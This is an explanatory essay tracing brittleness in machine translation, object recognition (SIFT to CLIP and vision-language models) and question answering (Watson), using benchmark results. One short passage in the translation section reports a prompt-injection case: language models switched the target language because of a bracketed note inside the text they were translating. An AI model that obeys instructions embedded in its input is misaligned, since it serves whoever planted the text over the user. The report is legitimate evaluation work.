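*Er schlägt dem Ausschuss nach langer Beratung eine neue Regelung vor.*

The sentence means "He proposes a new rule to the committee after long deliberation." By itself, "schlägt" usually means "hits" or "beats". Eight words separate it from "vor", so a table of short unbroken phrases is unlikely to have an entry containing both. The n-gram model uses only the previous few words, so it can't connect them either. A phrase-based system could easily produce "He beats the committee after long deliberation a new rule before." It might translate the shorter "Er schlägt eine Regelung vor" correctly, because that whole phrase could be in its table. Adding a few words that give a German reader no trouble could be enough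 to cause a mistranslation.

Engineers had partial remedies, such as phrases with gaps and models that used grammatical structure. *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation* (Koehn and Knowles, 2017) notes that such systems did better than plain phrase-based ones for Chinese–English and German–English.

### Encoder, decoder and attention

Neural translation uses the same encoder-decoder design as Whisper, except that the encoder turns source words, not sound, into lists of numbers. The probability of a whole translation is a product with one factor for each word:

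P(e | f) = P(e₁ | f) · P(e₂ | e₁, f) · P(e₃ | e₁, e₂, f) · …

Here f is the source sentence and e₁, e₂, e₃ are the words of the translation. Because every factor includes the whole of f, "vor" can influence the translation of "schlägt" however many words separate them, and phrase boundaries no longer block that influence.

The earliest encoder-decoders squeezed the whole source sentence into one list of numbers, and long sentences suffered. Attention gave the decoder access to every position instead. At output step t, the network assigns each source position i a weight αₜᵢ. The weights add up to 1, and the decoder receives the weighted sum

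cₜ = Σᵢ αₜᵢ hᵢ

where hᵢ is the encoder's list for position i. To write "proposes", the network might put a weight of 0.5 on "schlägt", 0.4 on "vor" and 0.1 on the rest.

Subword units let neural systems handle words outside their vocabulary. Byte-pair encoding starts from single characters and repeatedly merges the most frequent neighbouring pair until it reaches a set number of units, such as 50,000. Common words become single units and rare ones stay in pieces. In Koehn and Knowles's examples, their neural system split the surname "Elabdellaoui" into six pieces and copied it correctly. It split "choreographiertes" into three and translated it as "choreographed", while the phrase-based system left that word in German.

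Large language models depend less on parallel text than earlier systems did, because they learn mainly by predicting the next piece of ordinary text. They can also take in a whole document, where earlier systems usually translated each sentence alone. Developers either prompt them to translate or fine-tune them for it. In *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task*, Wu, Troshin and colleagues (2026) describe a system in which a language model writes a translation and then refines it repeatedly, producing a pool of candidates. Other language models compare the candidates in pairs and vote for the winner.

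### What the first neural systems did worse

Koehn and Knowles compared a neural system with Moses, a widely used phrase-based toolkit. They measured quality mostly by BLEU, which scores a translation from 0 to 100 by how much its short word sequences overlap with those of a human reference.

| Test | Neural | Phrase-based |
|---|---|---|
| Trained and tested on medical text (BLEU) | 39.4 | 43.5 |
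| Trained on medical text, tested on law (BLEU) | 3.9 | 10.2 |
| Trained on 0.4 million words (BLEU) | 1.6 | 16.4 |
| Trained on 385.7 million words (BLEU) | 31.1 | 28.4 |
| Words never seen in training, translated correctly | 60.1% | 53.2% |
| Source words left out, of 64,379 | 3,769 | 2,274 |

Phrase-based and neural systems both translated poorly outside the domain they were trained on, but they made different errors. Given the German for "Look around you", phrase-based systems trained on the wrong domain often left words untranslated, as in "Schaue by dich around." Two neural systems instead produced English with a different meaning. One trained on software manuals returned "Switches to paused", and one trained on the Koran returned "Take heed of your own souls."

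The neural system performed poorly when trained on small datasets, and needed about 15 million words of parallel text to catch up with the phrase-based system. It translated rare words better overall than the phrase-based system did, but still had trouble with verbs and adjectives that take many endings. For example, it translated an unfamiliar verb meaning "closed in on" as "stabbed", which turned a sentence about police closing in on a man into one about police stabbing him.

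The phrase-based system did better on sentences of 60 or more subword units, and beyond 80 the neural translations were much too short. Widening the beam search, which keeps several partial translations, should find better translations, but beyond a certain width (between 4 and about 30, depending on the languages) quality fell, mainly because the search favoured short outputs. The remaining challenge was word alignment, because the attention weights sometimes pointed at the wrong source word even when the translation was good. This made the system harder to interpret but did not make its output worse.

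In 2017, a critic could have cited Koehn and Knowles's "Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation" as strong evidence that brittleness recurs with each new paradigm. Neural translation had removed some old failures but was more brittle than phrase-based translation in other ways. Koehn and Knowles traced many of the problems to conditions that differed from those in training.

### The same six challenges today

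Domain mismatch has become a smaller problem but has not disappeared. *Salute the Classic* (2024) repeats the test by fine-tuning a large language model on one domain and testing it on others. The model did better outside its domain than earlier encoder-decoders, but its quality still dropped a lot. When trained on all the domains together, it was consistent but not as good as a specialist model in each. In the 2017 data, the neural system trained on all five domains had already scored 26.4 on film subtitles and 45.1 on medical text, above the specialists' 25.9 and 39.4, although it fell behind the specialist on software text. Since general-purpose language models are trained on most kinds of text, a user today is more likely to see a wrong technical term than a sentence unrelated to the source.

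Progress on data and long inputs is clearer. In *Last Translation Benchmark*, Zouhar, Bafna and colleagues (2026) name long inputs and reliance on parallel data as challenges that language models partly resolve. Results from the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT), which runs the field's main annual evaluation, support the claim about long inputs. Its English test passages in 2025 averaged about 95 to 179 words, depending on the type of text, and raters gave the best systems high marks on many of them. But each passage contains several sentences, so the results are weaker evidence of how well systems handle single sentences of 80 words.

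Rare words in themselves seem to cause few translation failures now. Zouhar and colleagues collected 3,456 examples that most leading models get wrong, and a language model labelled each with its sources of difficulty. Only two examples were labelled "rare word", compared with 1,086 for metaphor, 948 for words with several senses, and 453 for slang. Models evidently still mistranslate familiar words used in unfamiliar ways, such as "mon pain" ("my bread"), which French teenagers say for a crush.

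The narrow problem with beam width matters much less for a system like that of Wu and colleagues, which chooses among finished translations, but choosing the highest score can still go wrong. For *In the Blind*, Kanojia, Lo and colleagues (2026) had seven models translate 3,277 documents and picked winners with programs that estimate quality without a reference translation. The winners were in the wrong language in 54 of 198 cases for Kazakh, nearly all of them Russian, and in 63 of 198 for Belarusian, mostly Ukrainian. The programs scored fluent text in the wrong language above correct translations. A penalty based on automatic language identification removed the errors.

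### The dispute over human parity

In *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation* (2018), Hassan and colleagues at Microsoft claimed that their neural system had matched professional translators. Bilingual raters scored translations of news sentences from a WMT test set and showed no significant preference for the professionals' work.

Two replies the same year changed the evaluation conditions. *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, by Läubli, Sennrich and Volk, had professional translators choose between the human and machine versions, first for isolated sentences and then for whole documents. The raters preferred the human version more strongly when they saw documents. A sentence can be translated well on its own but use a different name for something than the sentence before it, and only a reader of the whole text would notice.

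*Attaining the Unattainable?*, by Toral, Castilho, Hu and Way, examined the original language of the Chinese test sentences. Some had been translated from English, so the system was translating them back, which is probably easier. On text first written in Chinese, the human translations were better than the system's. Professional translators also agreed with one another more than non-experts did, and were better at telling human translations from machine ones.

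The replies showed that the finding of parity depended on the raters, the source texts and the amount of context, all of which a later test can control. They did not show that the system was bad.

### WMT results on harder tests

WMT has since fixed most of these problems. Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, used only texts originally written in the source language, most of them recent, and kept each passage within its document. For news, speech and social media, they chose texts that a program predicted would be difficult. For most language pairs, professional translators marked the errors in each translation and scored it from 0 to 100.

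The best system, Gemini 2.5 Pro, was in the top group for 14 of 16 language pairs, and in 10 of those it equalled or beat the human translation. Human translations were in the top group for only 6 of the 15 pairs that had them. *REBEAL* (Kim, Park and Kim, 2026) shows the change in another set of WMT ratings, where the human translation came first in five of six language pairs in 2022 and 2023 and in none of three in 2024.

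This is much better evidence than the 2018 result, but the human translations were weaker than "human parity" suggests. Kim and colleagues found at least one marked error in 19% to 87% of the human passages, depending on the language pair. Kocmi and colleagues point out that WMT's translators are professionals, but their work doesn't get the editing that a published book or a sworn legal translation would. The raters also disagreed a good deal. For English to Chinese, where 10 systems ranked above the human translation, the correlation between raters was only 0.23.

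Zouhar and colleagues tested the other extreme by collecting examples that most systems fail. Contributors wrote each example with a correct translation and rules for checking other translations, and could submit it only if at least eight of ten systems failed it. In one example, "The two new nurses share the 100m men's world record," the leading systems used a feminine Czech word for the nurses, although the record implies that they are men. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed between 37% and 44% of the examples in the evaluation set, depending on which model did the checking, and Google Translate passed under 4%. These figures are a poor measure of ordinary quality, since the examples were selected for failure. The average pass rate rose from 7.2% to 89.8% when the researchers showed language models the checking rules before they translated. Some rules nearly state the answer, but the models could usually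 write an acceptable translation when told what to watch for.

### Languages with little text

The missing data now matters most for languages with little text of any kind. In WMT25, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 77.6 for English to Icelandic, compared with 87.5 for the human translation, and 78.8 for Estonian, compared with 83.1. Other systems' scores dropped much more. Claude 4 was 9 points behind the leader for Czech but 30 points behind for Icelandic, and Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, scored 10.5 for Icelandic.

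A model may nominally support a language but translate it poorly. NLLB, which Meta built to cover 200 languages, scored 75.6 for Bhojpuri, a language of northern India and Nepal, but only 24.1 for Icelandic. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 94.9 for Bhojpuri, just above the human translation's 92.6, so machine translation can work well for a language outside the usual European set.

For Maasai, spoken in Kenya and Tanzania, the top score was 9.8. The human translation got only 9.6, and the four raters agreed poorly, so these numbers can't establish how bad the systems were. Such languages are also hard to test, because there may be few qualified translators and raters. In one clear failure reported by Zouhar and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.5 translated "what's your name?" from Sandawe, a language of Tanzania, into Arabic as "have you seen the rabbit?"

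The 2026 WMT ratings also show a gap between models. Kanojia and colleagues used a program to select the translations they entered. Their entries matched the strongest systems when the program had chosen a leading commercial model's version, and scored up to 17 points lower when it had not.

### Applying the five questions to translation

Failures with separated words and unknown words are largely gone for well-resourced languages, on recent text that the systems were unlikely to have trained on. The best systems scored around 90 out of 100 on long passages for Ukrainian, Czech and German, which would be hard to do if they regularly lost track of verbs.

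How far quality falls on unfamiliar material is less certain, because there is no common set of baseline models for calculating effective robustness. In WMT25, the best score for Estonian was 96.8 on fiction and 71.0 on speech, where many systems worked from error-prone automatic transcripts. The fall was steeper for Egyptian Arabic. Half of the 18 systems that people rated scored below 4, probably because they wrote standard Arabic instead of the dialect. People switch between these varieties daily, so this looks like brittleness in the original sense. But GPT-4.1 scored 77.0, close to the human translation's 78.5, so the paradigm doesn't make this brittleness unavoidable.

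Human translators do about as well as the best systems on ordinary professional work in many language pairs. They still do better in some pairs, including ones with Icelandic, Estonian and Japanese, and on examples written to expose machine errors.

Tuning to the test also inflated some automatic scores. Shy-hunyuan-MT, whose developers used automatic quality scores as a training signal, came first in WMT25's automatic ranking for all but one language pair. Human raters put it well below the leaders in several pairs. In Egyptian Arabic, it ranked first by automatic score, but human raters gave it 3.2 out of 100. For 2026, WMT planned to have people rate all submitted systems instead of using automatic scores to choose which ones they would rate. The case for progress rests on human rankings, which are much harder to distort in this way.

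The new failures are harder to see than the old ones. A reader who saw "Schaue" in an English sentence knew something had gone wrong, but "police stabbed him" gives no such warning. Fluent but unfaithful translations still occur. Language models can also fail in a way that phrase tables could not, by following instructions in the text they are supposed to translate. In one example from Zouhar and colleagues, an English passage to be translated into French contains a bracketed note saying that the target language should be Japanese. Most of the language models switched to Japanese, while Google Translate translated the note into French along with the rest.

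## Object recognition from hand-designed features to training on web images

A computer stores a photograph as a grid of pixels, with three numbers for each pixel. Nearly all of these numbers change when the same chair stands in different light or faces another way, so a program can't recognise chairs by comparing pixels. Until 2012, most researchers dealt with this by designing measurements of the image, called hand-engineered features, and training a simple classifier on them.

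### Gradients, pooling and a linear classifier

The most successful features recorded gradients, meaning how sharply the brightness changes at a point and in which direction. SIFT (scale-invariant feature transform) took a small patch around a distinctive point and divided it into a 4 × 4 grid of cells. In each cell it added up the strength of the gradients in eight directions, which gave 4 × 4 × 8 = 128 numbers per patch. It also rotated each patch to a standard direction and scaled the numbers to a standard size, so tilting the camera or raising the contrast made little difference. HOG (histograms of oriented gradients), which was designed to find pedestrians, made similar measurements on a regular grid covering a whole window.

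A photograph might yield thousands of SIFT patches, but a classifier needs a list of fixed length. Engineers therefore grouped patches from many training photographs into perhaps 1,000 typical patterns, matched every patch in a new photograph to the nearest pattern, and counted the matches. This step, called pooling, discards most of the information about where things are. Part models, by contrast, kept track of the layout. A part model for a person had one HOG template for the whole body and smaller ones for parts such as the head and legs. Its score was the sum of the templates' match scores, minus a penalty for each part that was away from its usual place.

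A linear classifier then multiplied each measurement xᵢ by a learned weight wᵢ and added a constant:

s = Σᵢ wᵢxᵢ + b

The classifier reported a bicycle if the score s was above zero. As an invented example, suppose each spoke-like patch adds 0.5, each leaf-like patch subtracts 0.2, and b is zero. A bicycle with 40 spoke-like patches and 30 leaf-like ones scores 20 − 6 = 14. The same bicycle in front of a hedge, with 150 leaf-like patches, scores 20 − 30 = −10, and the classifier misses it. The score falls because pooling mixes the patches from the hedge with those from the bicycle.

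Pose and lighting caused similar trouble. A bicycle shows two large circles from the side but little more than a vertical line from the front, so the counts for the two views have almost nothing in common. A part model needed separate templates for them. Scaling the counts cancels an even change in brightness, but a low sun casts shadows whose sharp edges look like parts of the object. Engineers could prepare a system for any of these changes, but only if they anticipated it.

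### Learned features and the 2012 result

A convolutional network learns its own features. It slides a small grid of weights, called a filter, over the image, and at each position multiplies the weights by the numbers underneath and adds the results. For example, sliding the filter (−1, 0, 1) along a row of pixels with brightness 10, 10, 10, 90, 90 gives 0, 80, 80, so the filter responds only where dark meets light. Because the weights are the same at every position, the network can detect a pattern anywhere in an image after learning it in one corner. The next layer applies filters to the outputs of the previous one, so it can respond to combinations of edges, and later layers can respond to wheels or faces. Training adjusts the weights in all the filters together until the network labels the training photographs correctly.

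The decisive test was the annual ImageNet competition, with 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 categories. Entrants could give five guesses for each test photograph, and the top-5 error was the share of photographs for which all five were wrong. The winners in 2010 and 2011 used hand-designed features and had errors of 28.2% and 25.8%. In 2012, Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered a convolutional network, later known as AlexNet, and got 15.3%, while the next best team got 26.2%. The winning entry combined several networks, some of which had trained on extra photographs, but without those photographs the error was still 16.4%.

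By 2015 the best networks had an error of about 3.6%, below the 5.1% measured for one person who had practised the task. But all of these scores come from test images drawn from the same source as the training images, so they are weak evidence about brittleness.

### The first networks stayed brittle

The mildest test of these networks was ImageNetV2, the re-collected version of ImageNet's test set, on which accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) reports that the ranking of the models stayed almost exactly the same, and that each extra point on the old test came with more than one on the new. If the drop had come from developers tuning their networks to the old test, which they had used for years, the latest models would have lost the most. The networks were apparently sensitive to small differences in how people had selected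 the photographs.

ObjectNet made larger changes. Its makers paid people to photograph household objects at home, in specified rooms and from specified angles, so chairs lay on their backs and pans sat on beds. *Complementary datasets to COCO for object detection* (2022) reports 50,000 images in 313 categories, 113 of which also occur in ImageNet. Networks lost 40 to 45 points of accuracy on the shared categories.

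*ObjectNet Dataset* (2020) criticizes ObjectNet's makers for testing single-label classifiers on cluttered scenes with several objects. *The Foes of Neural Network's Data Efficiency Among Unnecessary Input Dimensions* (2021) reports that the drop in accuracy was much smaller when networks classified the object in isolation. The criticism is fair, but it is a weak defense of the networks, because it means that the background confused them, as it had confused the pooled SIFT features. In some popular datasets, networks could even name the category after researchers had removed the object from the picture.

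Unusual poses were still a problem. The tipped school bus that Marcus cites comes from an experiment by Alcorn and colleagues, who rotated computer models of familiar objects. A network that recognised these objects in their usual pose got 97% of the possible poses wrong. *Objaverse* (2022) attributes this to the way people take photographs, since few would photograph a television from behind. Networks also had trouble with distance. In *Are we done with object recognition?* (2017), a person moved objects back and forth in front of a robot, and a network trained on ImageNet failed when the objects were far away.

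Image damage that hardly hinders people made networks much less accurate. ImageNet-C applies 15 kinds of corruption, such as blur, noise and fog, at five strengths. ResNet-50, a standard network, correctly classified 76% of clean photographs but about 39% of the corrupted ones. Training on damaged images helped only with the same kind of damage. Geirhos and colleagues found in 2018 that networks trained on salt-and-pepper noise, which turns scattered pixels black or white, improved almost not at all on a similar-looking kind of noise.

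In 2019 Geirhos and colleagues offered a partial explanation. They made pictures in which shape and texture disagreed, such as a cat with elephant skin. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 96% of the time and ResNet-50 chose it 22% of the time. Texture is a good guide on ImageNet, but blur and noise destroy it and sketches lack it.

The oddest failures were adversarial examples, images that someone has altered very slightly in order to fool a network. The simplest recipe, which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy published in 2014, is

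x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL)

where L measures the network's error on image x, and the gradient ∇ₓL gives the direction in which each input number would have to change to increase that error. Every number moves by the same tiny amount ε. In their example, a network labelled a photograph "panda" with 57.7% confidence. After a change too small to see, the label was "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence.

The effect is so large because an image contains so many numbers. If a score is a weighted sum of 150,528 inputs (224 × 224 pixels in three colours) and the weights have an average magnitude of 0.01, changing each input by 0.007 in the worst direction moves the score by 150,528 × 0.01 × 0.007, or about 10.5. Deep networks behave almost linearly over small changes to the input, although they aren't linear overall.

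In 2019, the recurring-pattern thesis described object recognition fairly well. A new paradigm had cut error on the benchmark it was trained for from about 26% to under 4%, but it still made mistakes when backgrounds, poses or lighting changed.

### Matching images with captions

OpenAI released CLIP (Contrastive Language–Image Pre-training) in January 2021. It is also a deep network, but nobody labelled its training images by category. OpenAI collected 400 million images from the web together with the text that accompanied them, which is another case of weak supervision. Training works as follows:

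1. An image encoder turns each image into a list of numbers, and a text encoder turns each caption into a list of the same length.
2. For a batch of 32,768 pairs, the program computes the similarity sᵢⱼ of every image i to every caption j.
3. It converts the similarities into probabilities. The probability that image i belongs with its own caption is pᵢ = exp(sᵢᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(sᵢⱼ/τ), where τ is a number that the network also learns.
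4. Training adjusts both encoders to raise pᵢ, and does the same in the other direction, from captions to images.

In a batch of three pairs, an image's similarities to the three captions, after division by τ, might be 5 for its own caption and 3 and 2 for the others. The exponentials are about 148, 20 and 7, so p is 148/176, or 84%. Training raises the 5 and lowers the 3 and 2.

To classify photographs, a user writes a short text for each category, such as "a photo of a dog", and CLIP picks the text most similar to the image. Zero-shot tests are easy because CLIP needs only the category names. OpenAI's *CLIP* reports that an earlier version, which predicted the caption's words, was 4 to 10 times less efficient than matching images to captions.

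OpenAI compared its best CLIP network with ResNet-101, a network trained on ImageNet that happens to have the same accuracy there.

| Test set | Contents | ResNet-101 | CLIP, zero-shot | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | the home test of ResNet-101 | 76.2% | 76.2% | 0 |
| ImageNetV2 | photographs collected the same way | 64.3% | 70.1% | 5.8 |
| ImageNet Sketch | sketches | 25.2% | 60.2% | 35.0 |
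| ObjectNet | household objects in odd positions | 32.6% | 72.3% | 39.7 |
| ImageNet-R | paintings, cartoons, toys and other renditions | 37.7% | 88.9% | 51.2 |
| ImageNet-A | photographs that ResNet-50 got wrong | 2.7% | 77.1% | 74.4 |

CLIP's largest gain over ResNet-101 is the least informative, because the test images were ones that ResNet-50, a close relative of ResNet-101, had misclassified. Almost any different network would have looked good on them. ObjectNet is better evidence, because its pictures weren't chosen to defeat a particular network and were taken after OpenAI had collected CLIP's training images. Shi and colleagues showed that the size of CLIP's effective robustness depends on the baseline, but this doesn't affect the raw accuracies on ObjectNet, which are 72.3% for CLIP and 32.6% for ResNet-101.

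OpenAI also fitted a classifier to CLIP's features using ImageNet's training photographs. Accuracy on ImageNet rose by 9.2 points, to 85.4%, while average accuracy on seven shifted test sets fell slightly. OpenAI compares training on a benchmark to studying only past exam questions. Fine-tuning the whole network on ImageNet also makes it less robust, although *Interpreting CLIP* (2023) finds that the network keeps a significant part of its advantage.

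Object recognition improved in two stages, about eight years apart. Learned features reduced error on images similar to the training set but left most of the brittleness in place. CLIP, also a deep learning model, was no more accurate than ResNet-101 on ImageNet but did far better on unfamiliar pictures. In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in CLIP*, Fang, Wortsman and colleagues attribute the difference to the training data, not the use of captions.

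### Whether CLIP had already seen such pictures

Sketches and oddly placed chairs are unfamiliar to a network trained on ImageNet but may be familiar to one trained on the web. OpenAI searched CLIP's training data for copies of test images. Across 35 test sets, the median share of images with a copy was 2.2%, and the copies rarely changed a score by more than 0.1 points. Outsiders couldn't check this because OpenAI kept the data private, as *Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023) points out.

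In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) tested the objection on LAION, a public collection of captioned web images. Similarity did matter, since a network trained on LAION recognised about 35% of the test sketches that had no close match in the collection and up to 69% of those with a copy. For each test image, the researchers therefore found the most similar picture in ImageNet and deleted every LAION image that was more similar, so that the web data resembled the test no more closely than ImageNet did.

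For ImageNet Sketch, this meant deleting 8.3 million of about 200 million images. After retraining, accuracy on the sketches fell from 50.2% to 44.8%. An ordinary ImageNet network with the same accuracy on ImageNet would be expected to score about 14% on the sketches, so the retrained model kept most of its advantage over such networks.

A year later, much the same group challenged its own conclusion in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024). Deleting close matches to test images had removed a sketch of a dog if the test contained a similar one, but left sketches of other things. The group estimated that at least 11 million drawings, paintings and similar renditions had stayed in the data. This time it trained CLIP only on 57 million images that were almost certainly photographs.

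| Training data (57 million images each) | Accuracy on photographs | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| Random web images | 37.0% | 39.6% |
| 44 million photographs, 13 million renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |

These networks are small by current standards, which is why all the figures are low. Mayilvahanan and colleagues found the same ratio at every dataset size they tried, from 4 million to 57 million images, and expect it to hold for larger datasets.

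I take the two experiments to be compatible, and the objection to be about half right.

CLIP needs training pictures in the same style as the test pictures, but not near-copies of them. Its gains on ImageNet Sketch and ImageNet-R therefore come largely from coverage, which is how much of the variety found in use also appears in the training data. Its gains on photographs do not depend on having seen sketches and other renditions, since the network trained only on photographs was as robust on ImageNetV2, ObjectNet and ImageNet-A as the one trained on everything.

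The reason CLIP can handle sketches matters for styles that are rare on the web, though it makes no difference to a user who only has sketches to sort. OpenAI reports that zero-shot CLIP correctly reads only 88% of the handwritten digits in MNIST, an old and easy test set on which people score 99.75%.

### Backgrounds again

Another objection is that CLIP still relies on backgrounds. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, argue that existing tests overstate CLIP's robustness because their makers designed them with ImageNet networks in mind. Wang and colleagues' test, CounterAnimal, shows 45 kinds of animal in common and uncommon surroundings. *SwordBench* (2026) gives polar bears on grass as an uncommon example. CLIP networks lost a good deal of accuracy when the surroundings were uncommon, and ImageNet networks lost less. The paper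 adds that larger networks and better training data reduce the problem.

Two replies dispute the cause of the drop. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) argues that reliance on backgrounds can't explain all of it. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) finds that the two halves of CounterAnimal differ mostly in how hard the pictures are, and that the background causes only a small fraction of the errors. For example, a polar bear on grass may also be further away or partly hidden.

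A fairer test keeps the animal the same and changes only the background. The Waterbirds dataset does this by pasting cut-out birds onto new backgrounds. In *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022), CLIP correctly classified 88.3% of waterbirds over water and 70.1% over land. It correctly classified 99.1% of landbirds over land and 90.5% over water. *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (2022) added noise only to the backgrounds of loggerhead turtle photographs. CLIP's accuracy fell by 54 points and ResNet-50's by 74, but a network with the same design as CLIP's image encoder, trained in the ordinary way, lost only 31.

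CLIP does use backgrounds, and the replies to CounterAnimal don't change that, but it is unclear whether CLIP uses them more than older networks do. *Spurious Features Everywhere* (2022) collected photographs that contain a misleading cue but not the object, such as a bird feeder with no hummingbird, and found that models based on CLIP did no better than others. *From What to How* (2025) found CLIP more robust to such cues than ordinary linear classifiers. CounterAnimal can't settle the question because it was aimed at CLIP, which makes it as unfair to CLIP as ImageNet-A is to ResNet-50.

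### Noise, blur and hostile changes

CLIP's advantage is mostly confined to natural shifts. *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) found that it was generally no more robust than standard networks to synthetic changes and adversarial attacks. Adversarial attacks matter little for sorting holiday photographs, because people rarely meet adversarial examples by accident, but they are a serious problem for filtering banned images, where opponents will look for whatever gets past the filter. Blur and noise are a problem even without an opponent, because cheap cameras produce them every day.

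People also make mistakes on pictures with ordinary distortions. In 2021 Geirhos and colleagues tested 90 people and many networks on 17 sets of distorted or stylised pictures, which the people saw for a fifth of a second. The best networks, including CLIP, did better than people on most of the sets. People would probably have done better with more time, but distortions that a person can handle no longer always make networks fail.

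CLIP also introduced a failure that older networks could hardly have had, because it learned from text and so reads text in pictures. In a 2021 OpenAI demonstration, CLIP called an apple an iPod because a paper label with the word "iPod" was stuck to it. *From What to How* confirms that CLIP does significantly worse than linear classifiers when a picture contains misleading writing or when a category has an ambiguous name, such as "crane".

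### Five-legged dogs

Current vision-language models are large language models that also take in images, so a user can ask what is in a picture. Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Language Models are Biased*, tested five of them: Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3, o4-mini, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7. All five identified familiar animals, logos, flags and game boards and answered counting questions about them without error.

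The researchers then made one small change to each subject. They gave dogs a fifth leg, added a fourth stripe to the Adidas logo, and removed a piece from a chessboard. People checked the images and threw out any that were unclear. The models averaged 17.05% accuracy across all seven kinds of test, and the best, o4-mini, got 20.25%. When the animals had an extra leg, the models counted the legs correctly for 1% of birds and 2.5% of mammals.

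About 76% of all answers would have been right for the normal version. The models had recognised the dog and given the usual number of legs, so their perfect scores on the unaltered pictures don't show that they could count legs. Adding the subject's name to the image lowered accuracy by a further 2 to 6 points, while blanking out the background raised it by 21. On some questions, longer reasoning helped until accuracy reached about 40%, but even longer reasoning was associated with lower accuracy.

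Newer models have since replaced all five and may well do better. OpenAI had already reported the same weakness in CLIP, which was only slightly better than guessing at counting objects. This is brittleness in the strict sense, since one extra leg takes a model from perfect to almost always wrong. It hardly matters for sorting photographs, but it would be a problem for an inspector who wants to know whether a product is missing a part.

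### What is left of the old failures

Models that name the main object in a photograph now fail far less often when the pose, lighting or background changes. Perception Encoder, a CLIP-style network that Meta released in 2025, scored 85.4% on ImageNet and 88.2% on ObjectNet, both zero-shot. ObjectNet is easier in one respect because it has fewer categories to choose from, but ResNet-101 had the same advantage and scored 32.6%. Error rates still rise for particular combinations, such as a waterbird against a land background, and average accuracy over a whole test set does not reveal these failures.

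Comparisons with people depend on the task. OpenAI asked five people to name the breeds of cats and dogs in 3,669 photographs without any training, and they got 54% right, compared with 93.5% for CLIP. After seeing one example of each breed, they got 76%. People can learn new categories from far fewer pictures than CLIP needs. A classifier trained on CLIP's features needed 16 examples per category to match the score CLIP got from the category names alone. Counting a dog's legs is easy for people, but there is no published human score to compare with the 17% on altered objects.

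Tuning explains little of the gain. OpenAI did not train CLIP on the shifted test sets, and the 2023 experiment shows that near-copies were not the main reason for its scores. OpenAI acknowledged that it repeatedly checked results on full validation sets during development, and it says users may need trial and error to find wording that works. Both practices would raise scores somewhat, but not by 40 points on ObjectNet.

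The new failures are hard to notice. When a part model missed a bicycle, it produced no box or put the box in the wrong place. When a vision-language model gives four as the number of legs on a five-legged dog, the answer sounds plausible and the animal is correctly identified, so the user has no reason to doubt the answer without counting the legs in the picture.

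## Open-domain question answering from IBM Watson to large language models

Open-domain question answering means giving a short answer to a factual question on any subject, whereas a search engine returns pages to read. In the 2000s researchers measured it at the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a US government evaluation with plainly worded questions and about a million documents. PIQUANT, an IBM system that ranked in roughly the top five, answered about 33% of TREC's questions correctly. After IBM spent four weeks adapting it to clues from *Jeopardy!*, an American quiz show, it answered 13% of the clues correctly. Ferrucci, Brown and colleagues (2010) describe a similar result in *Building Watson* for the open-source system OpenEphyra, which scored 45% on TREC questions and under 15% on the clues.

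The clues are harder for people too, so brittleness doesn't explain the whole drop. But these systems relied on identifying the type of answer, such as a person or a city, before searching for it. In a sample of 20,000 clues, Ferrucci and colleagues found 2,500 different words for the type of answer. The 200 most common covered fewer than half of the clues, so rules written for those 200 would have missed most of the sample.

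### The "U.S. Cities" clue, stage by stage

In February 2011, IBM's Watson, which ran on a pipeline called DeepQA, beat two *Jeopardy!* champions, Ken Jennings and Brad Rutter. According to IBM's *Watson, ‘Jeopardy!’ champion*, it finished with $77,147, against $24,000 for Jennings and $21,600 for Rutter.

Watson's best-known mistake came at the end of the first match, in the category "U.S. Cities". The clue described a city whose largest airport is named for a World War II hero and whose second largest is named for a World War II battle. Watson answered Toronto, but the correct answer was Chicago, whose airports are O'Hare and Midway.

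DeepQA began with question analysis, parsing the clue and looking for a word that gave the type of answer, like "maneuver" in a clue about castling in chess. About 12% of clues have no such word, including this one, which refers to the city only as "its". The type appeared only in the category name. David Ferrucci, who led the project, explained after the match that Watson gave category names little weight because they often only hint at the answer (Rashid, 2011, *IBM's Watson Wins in 'Jeopardy,' Needs Lessons in U.S. Geography*). The second half of the clue also had no verb, which made it hard to parse. DeepQA could split a clue into two parts and look for an answer that fitted both, but here it apparently got little from the second part.

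Watson had no internet connection, so it then ran several search engines over its own store of encyclopedias, news, books and databases. The databases could directly answer fewer than 2% of clues. This stage only had to put the right answer somewhere on a long list, and the answer was among the top 250 candidates for about 85% of questions. Chicago was among them for this clue too, even though, as The New Atlantis (2011) points out, the clue contained no words with a strong and specific link to the city.

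The program then extracted several hundred candidate answers from the titles and passages it had found. A quick filter chose about 100 of them for closer study.

Watson searched again for each of those candidates, adding the candidate's name to the query, and applied more than 50 scoring programs to the results. Ferrucci and colleagues give the example of a clue about a man who received a presidential pardon on September 8, 1974. For the passage "Ford pardoned Nixon on Sept. 8, 1974," a scorer that counts shared words gives Ford and Nixon about the same score. Another scorer, which compares grammatical structure, gives Nixon a higher score because the clue describes the person who received the pardon.

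There was a surprising amount of evidence for Toronto at this stage. Its largest airport is named after Lester Pearson, who served in both world wars. Several places in the United States are called Toronto, and the Canadian city has a baseball team in the American League. A scorer could count Toronto's location in Canada as evidence against it, but no single scorer could rule it out.

Watson then merged different names for the same answer, such as "Abraham Lincoln" and "Honest Abe", and combined their scores. Nothing in Ferrucci's explanation suggests that merging caused the mistake.

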